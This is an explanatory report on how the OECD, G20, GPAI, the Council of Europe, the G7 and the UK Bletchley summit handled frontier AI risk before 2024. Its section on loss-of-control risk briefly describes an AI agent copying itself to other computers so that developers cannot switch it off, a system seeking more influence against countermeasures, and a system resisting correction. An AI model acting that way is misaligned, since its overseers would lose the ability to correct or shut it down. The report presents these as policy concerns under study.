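# Frontier AI risk in international forums before 2024: the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe, the G7, the G20 and the UK summit

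## What frontier AI risk meant in 2023, and the forums that already dealt with AI

Governments began to discuss artificial intelligence (AI) in international organisations around 2016. By the time the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, five forums had AI on their agendas: the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the G20, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), the Council of Europe and the G7. Their output included two closely related sets of principles, several expert reports, a draft treaty and a code of conduct for companies. Most of this work concerned the effects of AI on workers, consumers and citizens. The summit had a narrower subject that needed a definition, the dangers of the most capable models.

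### Frontier AI

*AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's official introduction to the meeting, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Most of them are foundation models, which developers train on broad data at scale and can adapt to many purposes. Narrow AI performs one task or a small set of tasks, such as playing chess.

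The definition is relative. It sets no threshold of computing power or test score and lists no products, so the set of frontier models changes whenever a developer releases a better one. Even in 2023, people disagreed about which models qualified. The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* (25 October 2023) included the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The Gradient Institute's *AI Safety Summit Policy Recommendations* (2023) excluded both models then behind ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Two governments could therefore agree that frontier AI was dangerous and still disagree about whether any product on sale qualified.

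The summit's agenda covered general-purpose models at the frontier and narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering. The organisers left out foundation models that lagged behind the frontier.

Part of the concern came from the way developers build these models. They first pre-train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, then fine-tune it on selected data to steer its behaviour. The UK government explained that developers could forecast fairly well how much better a larger model would predict text, but not which skills it would gain, and that users often found abilities that tests before release had missed. This is a problem for governments that regulate AI one use at a time, such as in hospitals or banks, because nobody has a full list of a general model's uses when it comes out.

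### Misuse and loss of control

The UK chose two categories of risk for the summit. One was misuse risk, the risk that someone uses a model's capabilities to do serious harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. For example, an attacker with little scientific training might ask a model how to obtain a dangerous pathogen and why an experiment keeps failing. The UK government cited studies in which models gave instructions for acquiring biological and chemical materials, and reported that existing models had some ability to troubleshoot laboratory work. It also conceded that experts disagreed about the size of the danger, that large practical barriers remained, and that researchers had not yet compared a model's help with that of an ordinary web search, which they would need to do to tell how much danger the model added.

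The evidence on cybercrime was firmer. Criminals already used AI to imitate the voices of trusted contacts and write persuasive fraudulent messages, but the models still made frequent errors, which limited their usefulness to unskilled attackers.

Loss-of-control risk is the risk that an advanced system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot reliably correct it. An AI agent is a program that takes long sequences of actions towards a goal without a person's involvement. Such an agent could, for example, copy itself to other computers so that its developers cannot switch it off. According to the UK government, no system could do this in October 2023, though researchers had seen agents complete some of the component tasks.

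The discussion paper describes two routes to loss of control. In the first, people hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or more effective, until taking the decisions back becomes too costly or too risky. This could happen without any developer intending it. In the second, a system tries to increase its own influence, for which it would need both a disposition to do so and enough capability to overcome countermeasures. Experts disagreed widely about these risks. Many thought the likelihood very low, and some argued that the subject drew attention away from present harms, while others thought a permanent and catastrophic loss of control was a real possibility. The summit's agenda therefore included both a risk supported by some evidence and this one, whose plausibility was disputed.

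### The harms that the forums had mostly discussed

The older texts address different concerns. In the preamble to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), governments named economic shifts, competition, changes in the labour market, inequality, democracy and human rights, privacy and digital security. A month later the trade and digital ministers of the G20 (2019) listed jobs, privacy, security, ethical issues and new digital divides. The Council of Europe took up AI as a question of human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In 2023 the UK government grouped misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation as wider societal risks, and left them to existing international processes and national governments.

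Even a simple hiring tool can learn from a company's past decisions to mark down applications from women. Rules about the use of AI can address this harm, because a rejected applicant can identify the employer and complain, and a court can apply discrimination law. A model that can help with a biological weapon is harder to control through such rules, because every product built on it inherits that ability and the first visible use may be the attack. The natural place for safeguards is therefore the model itself, before release, by testing what it can do and protecting it from theft.

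The two lists overlap. The 2019 OECD text already called for AI systems to pose no unreasonable safety risk under "foreseeable use or misuse", although it did not mention weapons or single out the most capable models. The UK government's discussion paper lists disinformation both as a societal harm and, when someone spreads falsehoods on purpose, as misuse. It also treats bias as a possible kind of alignment problem, where alignment is the effort to keep a system's goals and behaviour in line with human intentions. The older list also changed over time, and the OECD added misinformation and disinformation to its principles only in 2024.

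### The five forums

The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris in which 38 countries, most of them wealthy democracies, compare and co-ordinate their economic and social policies. It has a large permanent staff, and non-member countries can also commit to its recommendations.

The G20 is a regular meeting of the governments of the largest economies, including China, India and Russia. The European Union is also a member, and the African Union joined in September 2023. The G20 has no permanent staff. The country that holds the presidency for the year runs the agenda, and organisations such as the OECD contribute expertise.

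GPAI began in June 2020 as a partnership of 14 countries and the European Union. It brought together experts from industry, civil society, government and universities for research and practical projects. According to the *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), published by the UK government, it had a small permanent structure, with a secretariat at the OECD and centres of expertise in Montréal and Paris.

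The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg and separate from the European Union. Its permanent staff support committees that negotiate treaties. The Council of Europe's *Artificial intelligence* records that the negotiators of its AI treaty included the United States, Canada, Japan and other non-European states.

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, whose leaders meet every year with those of the European Union. Like the G20, it has no permanent staff and relies on the government that holds the chair, which was Japan's in 2023.

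The summit partly filled the gaps left by these memberships. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, counted nine countries at Bletchley, including China, that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or GPAI. The United Nations worked on AI in parallel. The member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021, and the Secretary-General set up an advisory body on AI in October 2023.

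### What each kind of text binds

International forums issue everything from speeches to treaties, and the titles of these documents are a poor guide to their force. According to the OECD's published guide to its own instruments, a Decision of its Council is legally binding on every member that does not abstain. A Recommendation, the form the OECD chose for AI, has no legal force. It is a political commitment, and the members and non-members that have accepted it, known as adherents, are expected to do their best to carry it out. A government that falls short may face awkward questions from its peers, but it cannot be taken to court.

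A declaration by leaders or ministers is looser still. It records what the governments present agreed on at the time, usually as general principles or long-term goals, and any follow-up depends on their continued interest. The G20 ministers stated that the AI principles attached to their text were non-binding. The Bletchley Declaration from the UK summit is also this kind of document. According to the UK government, it set out an initial common understanding of frontier AI and committed countries to further joint work on the evidence about its risks.

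Governments write or endorse a voluntary code of conduct, but each company decides whether to follow it. The code that the G7 issued in October 2023 is for organisations that develop "advanced AI systems", the G7's term for roughly what the UK called frontier AI. Such a code carries no penalty of its own, but it can become binding later if a legislature copies it into law or a customer writes it into a contract.

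Expert reports are not binding, even on the governments that pay for them. The UK's discussion paper opens with a notice that it represents neither government policy nor the views of its expert reviewers. Such reports can still provide evidence and a shared vocabulary for people negotiating other texts, and GPAI's founders had this kind of contribution in mind.

A treaty, like an OECD Decision, is legally binding, but its provisions bind only those that join it, and only once it has entered into force. To enter into force, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, its treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, needs ratification by five signatories, at least three of them Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The treaty had 21 signatures by September 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two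 Years* (2026). A signature signals an intention to join but does not yet bind a state to the treaty's provisions, although the general law of treaties obliges the state not to undermine the treaty in the meantime. Even a treaty in force reaches companies mainly through the laws that each state passes to comply with it.

Legally binding agreements also take longer to produce. The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019, about a year after it decided to form an expert group in May 2018. The G7 finished its code five months after its leaders' request. The Council of Europe began studying the feasibility of a treaty in 2019 and opened one for signature in September 2024.

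### Timeline, 2016 to November 2023

The forums drew on one another's work. The G20 took its principles from the OECD, and GPAI's founders cited the OECD Recommendation as the statement of their shared values. *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, from the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, traces GPAI to a Canadian and French statement of June 2018 and reports that G7 science and technology ministers agreed in May 2020 to launch it. For the treaty, Digital Policy Alert's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* gives the dates of the formal request and the first consolidated draft.

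| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | The OECD holds a foresight forum on AI; the G20 starts its discussions of the digital economy under China's presidency |
| 2017 | The OECD holds an international conference on AI policy |
| May 2018 | An OECD committee agrees to form an expert group on AI principles |
| June 2018 | Canada and France issue the statement that leads to GPAI |
| 2019 | The Council of Europe gives an ad hoc committee the task of studying whether a treaty on AI is feasible |
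| 22 May 2019 | The OECD Council adopts the Recommendation on AI |
| June 2019 | G20 ministers issue AI principles taken from the OECD text, and G20 leaders welcome them in Osaka |
| 15 June 2020 | Fifteen founding members launch GPAI |
| 30 June 2022 | The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers asks a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence to draft a binding treaty, as Digital Policy Alert records |
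| May 2023 | G7 leaders, meeting in Hiroshima, begin the Hiroshima AI Process, their joint work on advanced AI systems |
| 7 July 2023 | The Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes a consolidated working draft of the treaty |
| 30 October 2023 | G7 leaders release guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI systems |
| 1–2 November 2023 | The UK hosts the AI Safety Summit, and the participating governments issue the Bletchley Declaration |
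| 8 November 2023 | The OECD Council revises its definition of an AI system to make clear that it covers generative AI, which produces text, images and other content |

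## The OECD: a non-binding standard and the staff to maintain it

The OECD produced the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and most of the other forums later borrowed from it. Its advantage over the G7 and G20 texts, which are also non-binding, is a permanent staff who collect information on national policies, run expert groups and propose changes when the wording becomes outdated.

### How the OECD wrote the principles

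OECD staff spent the first two years mapping the technology, studying its economic and social effects and describing what governments and other organisations were doing about it. In May 2018 the Committee on Digital Economy Policy (now the Digital Policy Committee), where delegates from member governments discuss digital questions, agreed to form a group of experts to work out what AI principles should cover.

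More than 50 experts joined the group. Its chair, the Korean vice-minister Wonki Min, also chaired the committee that had set it up. The OECD lists participants from the governments of member countries and of Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and from IBM, Microsoft, trade unions, privacy organisations and universities. Jack Clark, the policy director of OpenAI, and Verity Harding of DeepMind took part as invited experts, so two companies that later built frontier models had a say in the text. Taking part did not commit anyone to adopting the Recommendation, and at the end of 2023 neither Russia nor the United Arab Emirates had adhered to it.

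The group met four times: in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019 and in Dubai in February 2019. One subgroup discussed what AI is, and another discussed the life cycle of an AI system, from design to operation. The OECD published the results as *Scoping the OECD AI Principles*. The paper gave a shared description of both and informed the draft Recommendation.

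Governments then took over, and the committee wrote the draft, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the text at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. The OECD Council, meeting at ministerial level, adopted it on 22 May. Forty-two countries adopted the principles that day, according to *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019) from the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre with two people in the expert group.

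The Council also instructed the committee to develop practical guidance, provide a forum for governments to exchange information, and report within five years on how far adherents had put the Recommendation into practice. In February 2020 the OECD launched an informal Network of Experts and the AI Policy Observatory, a website with a database of national policies. According to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024), the committee created the network because the first expert group had worked well. By April 2024 the network had more than 400 experts in six groups (OECD, *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

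The Working Party on AI Governance, the OECD's first official body on AI, dates from March 2022, according to the OECD's timeline of its AI work. Government delegates sit in the working party and direct the Observatory. The experts advise them, and the committee above them reports to the Council. The working party replaced an expert group that had compared how countries carried out the OECD's recommendations to governments, according to the OECD's description of the working party. These bodies can gather information and revise a text, but they have no power to inspect an AI developer or penalise a government.

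### The ten principles and the one about safety

The Recommendation contains ten principles in two groups. The first five apply to everyone who develops, deploys or operates AI, and cover growth that benefits everyone, respect for human rights and fairness, openness about how systems reach their results, safety and security, and accountability. The other five are recommendations that governments invest in research, foster a digital ecosystem, shape policies that help bring trustworthy AI into use, prepare workers for change, and co-operate internationally. The principles cover both promotion and protection, and four of the five recommendations to governments mainly concern the growth of AI and adjustment to it.

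Principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety, comes closest to the concerns of the 2023 summit. The 2019 version had three paragraphs. Under the first, AI systems should work properly and pose no unreasonable safety risk throughout their life cycle, in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions. The second covered traceability, which means keeping records of datasets, processes and decisions so that someone can analyse afterwards why a system produced a result. Under the third, those responsible should manage risks such as bias and threats to privacy, digital security and safety. They should do so systematically and continuously at each phase of the life cycle, according to their role and ability to act.

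Suppose a developer in 2020 had trained a model that could guide an untrained person through producing a pathogen. A conscientious developer could have found much guidance in these paragraphs. Misuse of such a model is foreseeable, so the developer should have guarded against it. Risk management applies at every phase, including testing, so it should have started before release. The developer should also have kept records of the training data, which would help explain where the dangerous knowledge came from.

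A less careful developer could have claimed to follow the same text while doing very little. The OECD did not define "unreasonable" risk or say who should judge it, which in practice left the judgement to the company. The word "foreseeable" causes a further difficulty with general-purpose models, because the principle offered the weakest protection against abilities that surprised their developers. It also lacked several measures that people later proposed for frontier models:

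- a test for dangerous capabilities, by the developer or by an outsider;
- a duty to tell a government about the results;
- specific protection of the trained model against theft, beyond the general call for security;
- a point at which the developer should withhold the model or stop its training.

The 2019 text contained even less on loss of control. Principle 1.2 included safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination", and the definition of the life cycle allowed for an operator to decide to retire a system at any time, but neither passage covered a system that resists correction. The definition of an AI system, which referred to "human-defined objectives", assumed that a system pursues the goals people have given it, whereas the loss-of-control debate is about cases where it does not.

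These gaps are understandable in a text from 2019, when the experts had to cover everything from recommendation software to self-driving cars. Governments also read Principle 1.4 as covering known systems in known settings. As examples of how adherents applied it, the OECD listed impact assessments for automated decisions in the Canadian and Mexican public sectors, Turkish and American measures on data records, and laws on self-driving cars in six countries. None of these concerns the capabilities of a general-purpose model.

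### A new definition of an AI system

The OECD revised its definition of an AI system before it revised the principles. The committee and its working party approved a draft on 16 October 2023, and the Council adopted it on 8 November, a week after the Bletchley summit. Approval was quick because the delegates who had to agree were already meeting regularly, which is one advantage of a standing organisation.

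The OECD previously defined an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. The new definition describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, for objectives that may be explicit or implicit. The OECD added "content" to the list of outputs with generative AI in mind. It also replaced "real" environments with "physical" ones and acknowledged that the input may come from people or machines.

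The last sentence of the definition now states that systems differ in their autonomy and in their adaptiveness after deployment. In a post on the update, the OECD explained that some systems keep changing in use, such as voice recognition that adapts to its user's voice. It added that the old phrase about "varying levels" of autonomy could be misread as describing a single system whose autonomy changes over time. Because a definition of one or two sentences leaves many borderline cases open, the committee approved an explanatory memorandum in December, which the OECD (2024) published in March as *Explanatory Memorandum on the Updated OECD Definition of an AI System*.

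The removal of "human-defined" is the most interesting edit for loss-of-control risk, because the definition now plainly covers a system that has picked up an unintended objective in training. The OECD presented the change as a clarification about objectives, and its explanation does not refer to dangerous systems.

The OECD revised its definition of an AI system expecting the European Union to use it in the AI Act, its general law on AI, according to Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation*. In April 2024, the OECD reported that both the AI Act and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention had adopted the updated definition. The OECD's current overview of the principles also lists the United States and the United Nations as users of its definition of an AI system and its life cycle.

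This is the OECD's clearest success. A company that operates in several countries can expect their laws to distinguish AI from other software in about the same way, and officials can compare rules without first reconciling definitions. But the definition does not classify systems by how dangerous they are, so a spam filter and the most capable model of the day both meet it. To single out frontier models, legislators need a further test, such as the computing power used in training or the results of an evaluation, and the OECD definition gives no guidance on what that test should be.

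### The revision of May 2024

The principles themselves changed on 3 May 2024, when ministers again met as the OECD Council. The revision altered the safety provisions as follows.

| Subject | Text of 2019 | Text of May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | No unreasonable safety risk under foreseeable use or misuse | The same for safety and security risks, plus safeguards against intentional misuse, unintentional misuse and uses outside the intended purpose |
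| Human control | Safeguards such as a capacity for human determination | Safeguards such as human agency and oversight, plus mechanisms to override, repair or decommission a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways |
| Information about systems | Enough to foster a general understanding | The same, with capabilities and limitations named |
| Records and risk management | Part of the safety principle | Part of the accountability principle, with co-operation between developers, suppliers and users where appropriate |
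| False information | No mention | Action on misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, with respect for freedom of expression |

The OECD's stated general reason was the need to reflect developments in technology and policy, "including with respect to generative AI", and to make the Recommendation easier to apply. The OECD's implementation report said that malicious actors might exploit AI systems for cyber-attacks or disinformation, but did not mention biological weapons.

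In proposing the clause on overriding and decommissioning, the implementation report cited discussions about people losing control over AI systems, and named the UK summit and the meetings then planned in Korea and France as venues for them. Generative AI was therefore not the only reason the OECD gave for the revision. The reference to the summit does not show that the summit caused the revision. The Council had ordered a five-year review in 2019, the text already called for human safeguards, and OECD experts had been discussing control over dangerous models before the Bletchley summit. When the OECD later summarised the changes alongside the official text, it attributed this clause to "safety concerns" and did not mention the summit.

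The new text is harder for the developer in the earlier example to evade, because its safeguards explicitly cover deliberate misuse and include a way to shut the system down. But the mechanisms should be in place only "as appropriate", and nobody has to show that they work. The clause is also written as if the developer still controls the system. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, it can withdraw its own copy but not the copies on other people's computers, and the principles do not address whether that should affect the decision to publish. The OECD also did not add a test for dangerous capabilities or a threshold for extra precautions.

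### The expert group on AI futures

The OECD knew more about frontier risk in 2023 than its principles show. In April 2023 it formed an Expert Group on AI Futures within its network, together with the foresight unit in the Secretary-General's office. The chairs were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Francesca Rossi of IBM; and Michael Schönstein, a German government official. The OECD's concept note for the group (2023) covered best practices in AI safety and the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that could exceed human intelligence across a broad range of activities. The OECD wrote that views on the timing differed, but that experts broadly agreed on the need to plan for the possibility well in advance.

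The group first did work for an outside body on 31 May 2023, when its three chairs led a discussion of generative AI at the G7's request. The OECD's *Generative AI Expert Meeting May 2023 Summary* (2023) records the discussion. For a longer project, a survey, OECD staff and the experts compiled a list of 131 possible future developments: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions. From August the experts scored each one from 0 to 10 for its importance to governments, and again for its "actionability", meaning how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve if they had the political will. The staff also calculated how much the experts disagreed about each item.

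The experts discussed early results on 18 and 20 September 2023, six weeks before the summit. According to the OECD (2024) summary, they agreed particularly on controlling dangerous models while preventing concentrations of power. They also seemed to agree that a complete ban on advanced AI would do harm, whereas more controlled release might help. The staff's list of desirable futures began with controlled training and deployment of high-risk models. This was close to the agenda the UK was preparing, although the OECD's official principles did not mention such models.

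The experts did not agree on everything. One thought that governments should put AI's broad effects on society ahead of narrower questions of safety, and pointed out that countries in the Global South had different needs. Another agreed that governance was the final goal but saw safety work as a way to build governments' capacity to regulate. They also disagreed about whether nuclear treaties were a useful model for AI. Some suspected that safety had scored well partly because it was easy to grasp, and that risks had scored above benefits for a similar reason. The OECD withheld the scores at this stage because responses were still arriving, so the September meeting shows the direction of expert opinion but not its strength.

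Publication took another year. According to the OECD's summary (2024), by the group's fifth meeting the list had shrunk slightly, to 38 risks, 21 benefits and 66 policy options, and the experts were preparing a report on the ten most important of each. The report, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (OECD, 2024), appeared on 14 November 2024. Its priority risks include more sophisticated cyber-attacks, manipulation, disinformation and fraud, and its priority benefits include faster scientific progress and higher productivity.

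The group held its sixth meeting on the same day, and much of the material came from the summit series. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, presented the draft of the international scientific report on advanced AI that grew out of the Bletchley Declaration. OECD staff and two outside researchers then presented a survey on thresholds, a subject that governments had stressed at the Seoul summit. A threshold here is a level of risk, capability or computing power beyond which a developer or regulator should take extra measures. According to the OECD (2025) summary, 166 members of its expert network took part in the survey and 45 people answered a public consultation.

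Respondents agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that different purposes needed different kinds of threshold. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify thresholds. The obstacles they named were conflicts of interest, a lack of reliable methods for measuring capabilities and risks, and disagreement about what should happen when a system exceeds a threshold. At the meeting, some participants asked whether thresholds suited every case. A speed limit works because danger rises steeply above a certain speed, but some AI risks may not rise that way.

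The group then discussed its work for 2025. Proposals covered AI agents, red lines in high-risk industries and safety by design. Participants preferred to concentrate on scenarios of how AI capabilities might develop, which they saw as the group's comparative advantage, and warned against duplicating projects elsewhere. The OECD could bring well-known safety researchers and officials together, and had done so before the summit. But the group was informal, it met under a rule against attributing remarks to speakers, and its findings bound no government. The only passage on loss of control in the official text, the clause added in May 2024, came through the working party and the Council.

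### What governments did with the principles

The five-year review is the most complete account of the principles in practice. By December 2023 the Recommendation had 46 adherents: the 38 OECD members and Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. In January 2024 the Observatory's database held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, including 850 from the adherents and the European Union. Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017, but 41 adherents had one by the time of the review.

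Some governments had drawn on the OECD text. Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye built the principles into their national strategies, and the United Kingdom and Israel reflected them in their own principles for regulators. The United States used the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems in a widely known guide to risk management. The scheme sorts systems by context, so software for detecting diseases receives closer attention than software for translation. This suits the older concerns better than the newer ones, because a general-purpose model may do both jobs.

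Twice a year, OECD staff ask contacts in each country to report its policies, so the database contains what governments choose to report. An entry may be a law, a research programme, a training course or a public consultation. About 400 entries concern computing power, data and other parts of the digital ecosystem, and about 290 concern research funding. The OECD concluded that the evidence indicated progress on one principle after another, but a count of initiatives does not show how well any of them worked, or whether a government would have launched them without the Recommendation. Few countries had set up ways to evaluate their own strategies.

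Adherents gave a more mixed account in their responses to a questionnaire that the OECD sent to its working party's delegates in December 2023. Most reported benefits, such as a common basis for national policy. The main complaint was that the principles were so broad that officials struggled to turn them into practical measures. Some also lacked the technical knowledge or the money. Delegates asked for detailed guidance, technical standards, certification and better monitoring, and some wanted the OECD to assess whether the principles applied to frontier and foundation models.

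The questionnaire also included questions about advanced AI that the OECD had taken from a questionnaire it prepared for the G7. The highest risks in the responses were cybersecurity threats and disinformation, followed by bias and discrimination and risks to safety. The leading opportunity was productivity. Several adherents said the principles were valuable but might need support from regulation to deal with the risks. One thought more work might be needed to assess how effective the principles were, particularly against risks from frontier systems, and called for additional assurance techniques and standards.

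The OECD's chart of risks combines responses from only 7 of the 46 adherents, compared with 17 for its chart of opportunities, and the report does not explain the difference. Respondents chose five items from a ready-made list, and for risks they were asked about those generative AI might pose to national and regional goals. The ranking therefore reflects what a few governments worried about at the end of 2023, and is not evidence that adherents as a whole placed cyber-attacks above biological misuse or loss of control.

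### Wording and conduct

The evidence that others have copied the OECD's wording is strong, because anyone can compare the texts. The evidence that the principles changed government policy is weaker, because it relies on self-reporting and on strategies that many countries might have written anyway. The review contains almost no evidence about the conduct of AI developers, and it does not identify one that tested a model more thoroughly, delayed a release or built in a means of shutting a system down because of Principle 1.4. The OECD's catalogue listed more than 700 tools for trustworthy AI, 34 of them specifically for generative AI, but the existence of a tool does not show that anyone uses it.

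In the OECD's defence, a text addressed mainly to governments can be expected to reach companies late and through national law. The definition has reached developers in the European Union, who now have to consider whether their products fall under an act that uses the OECD's concept of an AI system. But the definition determines only which systems the act covers, and EU legislators wrote the duties. The spread of the definition is therefore poor evidence that the safety principle has had a similar effect.

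Better evidence would have to come from the developers. The OECD has moved some way in this direction since 2024, and now runs a voluntary framework for the G7 through which companies report how they manage risks. To improve its information about harm, it also runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the international press. Its paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* distinguishes incidents, in which harm has occurred, from hazards, which are potential dangers. Hazards matter more for frontier risk, since a government would want to learn of a dangerous capability before someone uses it, but press reports are a poor source for what a company finds in its own tests.

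The rest of the OECD's AI work has grown. In July 2024 it merged this work with that of GPAI. By October 2025 its policy database covered more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, and it had issued trial indicators of what AI systems can do. In August 2026 it counted 47 adherents, one more than at the end of 2023. The principles have not changed since May 2024. The committee must next report to the Council on them by May 2029, and at least every ten years after that. The OECD can amend the text sooner if its members agree, as it did when it changed the definition in 2023.

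## The G20: the same principles for a group that includes China and Russia

China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, six of the 19 countries in the G20, did not join the OECD Recommendation of May 2019. By the end of June, all six had accepted the OECD's five principles as the G20 AI Principles. The G20 kept the wording of the principles, but to get the six governments' agreement it dropped most of the arrangements that the OECD had built around them.

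### A new chair every year

The G20 presidency passes to another member every 1 December. For the next year, that country's government chooses the priorities, schedules the meetings, invites guests and circulates the drafts. Finance ministries and central banks negotiate in one track. The leaders' personal representatives, called sherpas, run a second track that covers most other subjects, including AI. Ministers agree statements in their own fields, and the leaders adopt a declaration at the annual summit. The members work by consensus, so a single government can hold up wording it dislikes.

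The chair has a great deal of discretion. When the United States took over in December 2025, it announced that it would not invite South Africa, a member and the previous chair, to any meeting of its presidency, as Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales* reported. A determined chair can also move quickly, but after a year it hands over to a government with its own priorities, and no permanent office tracks whether members have kept their commitments.

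Japan, which held the G20 presidency in 2019, started with the OECD's finished text. As an OECD member, it could follow the draft through the organisation's committee, which approved it in March. Its officials therefore probably had longer to canvass other governments than the 18 days between the OECD's adoption of the principles on 22 May and the G20 ministers' agreement on 9 June. Senior Japanese officials travelled around the world to gather support, according to *Step by step, world leaders strive to find consensus on AI development* (2019), an article from the research-policy news service Science|Business. The United States and China both stressed economic growth and national autonomy, while the European Union and Canada wanted international co-ordination to protect privacy and social solidarity. Japan brokered between them, helped by governments' view of the OECD as a fairly neutral,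 expert source.

The G20's trade and digital economy ministers held their first joint meeting in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June. The Japan Times reported on the opening day that AI had never been on the agenda of G20 talks before, and that it was uncertain whether ministers would agree on the OECD's principles. The ministers did agree, and attached the principles to their statement as an annex. At the Osaka summit on 28 and 29 June, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe chaired a session on innovation that covered AI, according to the *G20 Osaka Summit (Summary of Outcome)* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The G20 leaders then committed to "a human-centered approach to AI" and welcomed the principles, which they described as non-binding.

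The G20 Research Group, a University of Toronto project that tracks the leaders' promises, later listed the commitments made in Osaka. It treated the human-centred approach as the commitment and put the leaders' welcome of the principles in brackets after it.

### What the annex kept and what it left out

The ten points in the G20 annex match those of the 2019 OECD text word for word, apart from spelling and punctuation, but the material around them differs.

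| Part of the text | OECD Recommendation, May 2019 | G20 annex, June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Five principles for those who develop and use AI | Adherents should promote and implement them | The G20 "supports" them |
| Five recommendations to governments | Adherents should implement them | The G20 "takes note" of them |
| Definitions of "AI system", "AI actors" and other terms | Included | Left out |
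| Statement that the principles form a whole | Included | Left out |
| Guidance, exchange of information and a report within five years | Assigned to an OECD committee | Left out |

Diplomats take note of a text to acknowledge it without approving it. The G20 governments therefore supported the duties of companies and other users of AI, but only acknowledged the list of things that they themselves should do. One likely reason is that the last of the five recommendations is for governments to work together "in the OECD and other global and regional fora". Six of the G20 governments had not adhered to the OECD text, and none of the six belonged to the organisation. The ministers softened the contrast a little by presenting the annex in their statement as guidance for policy makers to consider, with special attention to developing countries.

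The missing definitions affect who the principles cover. Under the principles, "AI actors" should respect human rights, and the OECD defined AI actors to include any organisation that deploys or operates AI, such as a police force that uses face recognition. The G20 annex uses the term without defining it, so a government can read the duty as applying only to private companies. The annex also has no statement that the principles belong together, so a government can emphasise the principle on growth and pass over the one on rights.

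The G20 annex kept the OECD's safety principle unchanged, so in June 2019 China and Russia supported its sentence on "foreseeable use or misuse". Because the annex copied the 2019 wording, it has the same weaknesses and does not include the OECD's 2024 revision.

### Agreement on words

China and Russia gave up very little by accepting the annex. It had no legal force, it did not make them adherents to the OECD Recommendation, and nobody would report on their progress. They did object to an earlier draft that described the G20's text as "based on" the OECD's work, and the negotiators changed the phrase to "drawn from". Science|Business explained that G20 members outside the OECD, including China and Russia, did not want to appear to endorse an OECD statement.

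China and Russia also had reasons to like the content, since most of the recommendations to governments concern the growth of AI. Russian officials had taken part in the OECD's expert group. On 18 June, between the two G20 meetings, an expert group working for China's science ministry published its own recommendations on AI ethics and urged developers to observe traditional Chinese values such as harmony and friendliness.

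The phrase "democratic values" may have been easy for the two governments to accept, although it looks like the hardest one. The Chinese Communist Party lists democracy, freedom and the rule of law among its "core socialist values", so a Chinese official could support the principle without conceding anything about how China is governed. Governments that agreed on substance would reach similar conclusions about actual cases. If a city used face recognition to identify people at a peaceful protest, many officials in Europe would call this a violation of privacy and freedom, while the authorities in an authoritarian state could defend it as lawful protection of public order. Both could cite the annex, which contains no procedure for deciding between them.

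Democracies disagreed about the wording too. Some participants in the OECD's meetings thought the accountability principle could apply to companies that sell faulty AI software. Others replied that the drafters would have written "liable" if they had meant to make such companies easier to sue.

The G20's use of the phrase "democratic values" also suggests that the agreement was limited. In their 2019 statement, ministers used the phrase only in the annex, not in the section on AI. It does not appear in the passage on AI that G20 leaders adopted in 2023 or in the statement that ministers issued in 2026.

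Agreement on safety is more plausible because it depends less on a country's political system. Hospitals in Shanghai and Chicago both need diagnostic software that works, and neither government wants criminals to use an AI system to attack its banks. When the United Kingdom invited China to Bletchley Park in 2023, the two countries had already supported the same sentence about misuse for four years, but no one had tested whether they would apply it in the same way.

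### From Riyadh to New Delhi

Saudi Arabia took over the G20 presidency for 2020 and planned to continue the work on AI with an emphasis on employment. During the pandemic, the digital ministers met by video on 22 and 23 July and reaffirmed their support for the principles. Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Ministers reiterate commitment to promoting human-centred AI* reports that they also listed examples of national policies on research, digital infrastructure, regulation and skills. These headings come from the recommendations that the G20 had only taken note of a year earlier, so the members were willing to use those recommendations at least to organise a list. The ministers also welcomed a dialogue that the Saudi presidency had held on trustworthy AI in the pandemic response.

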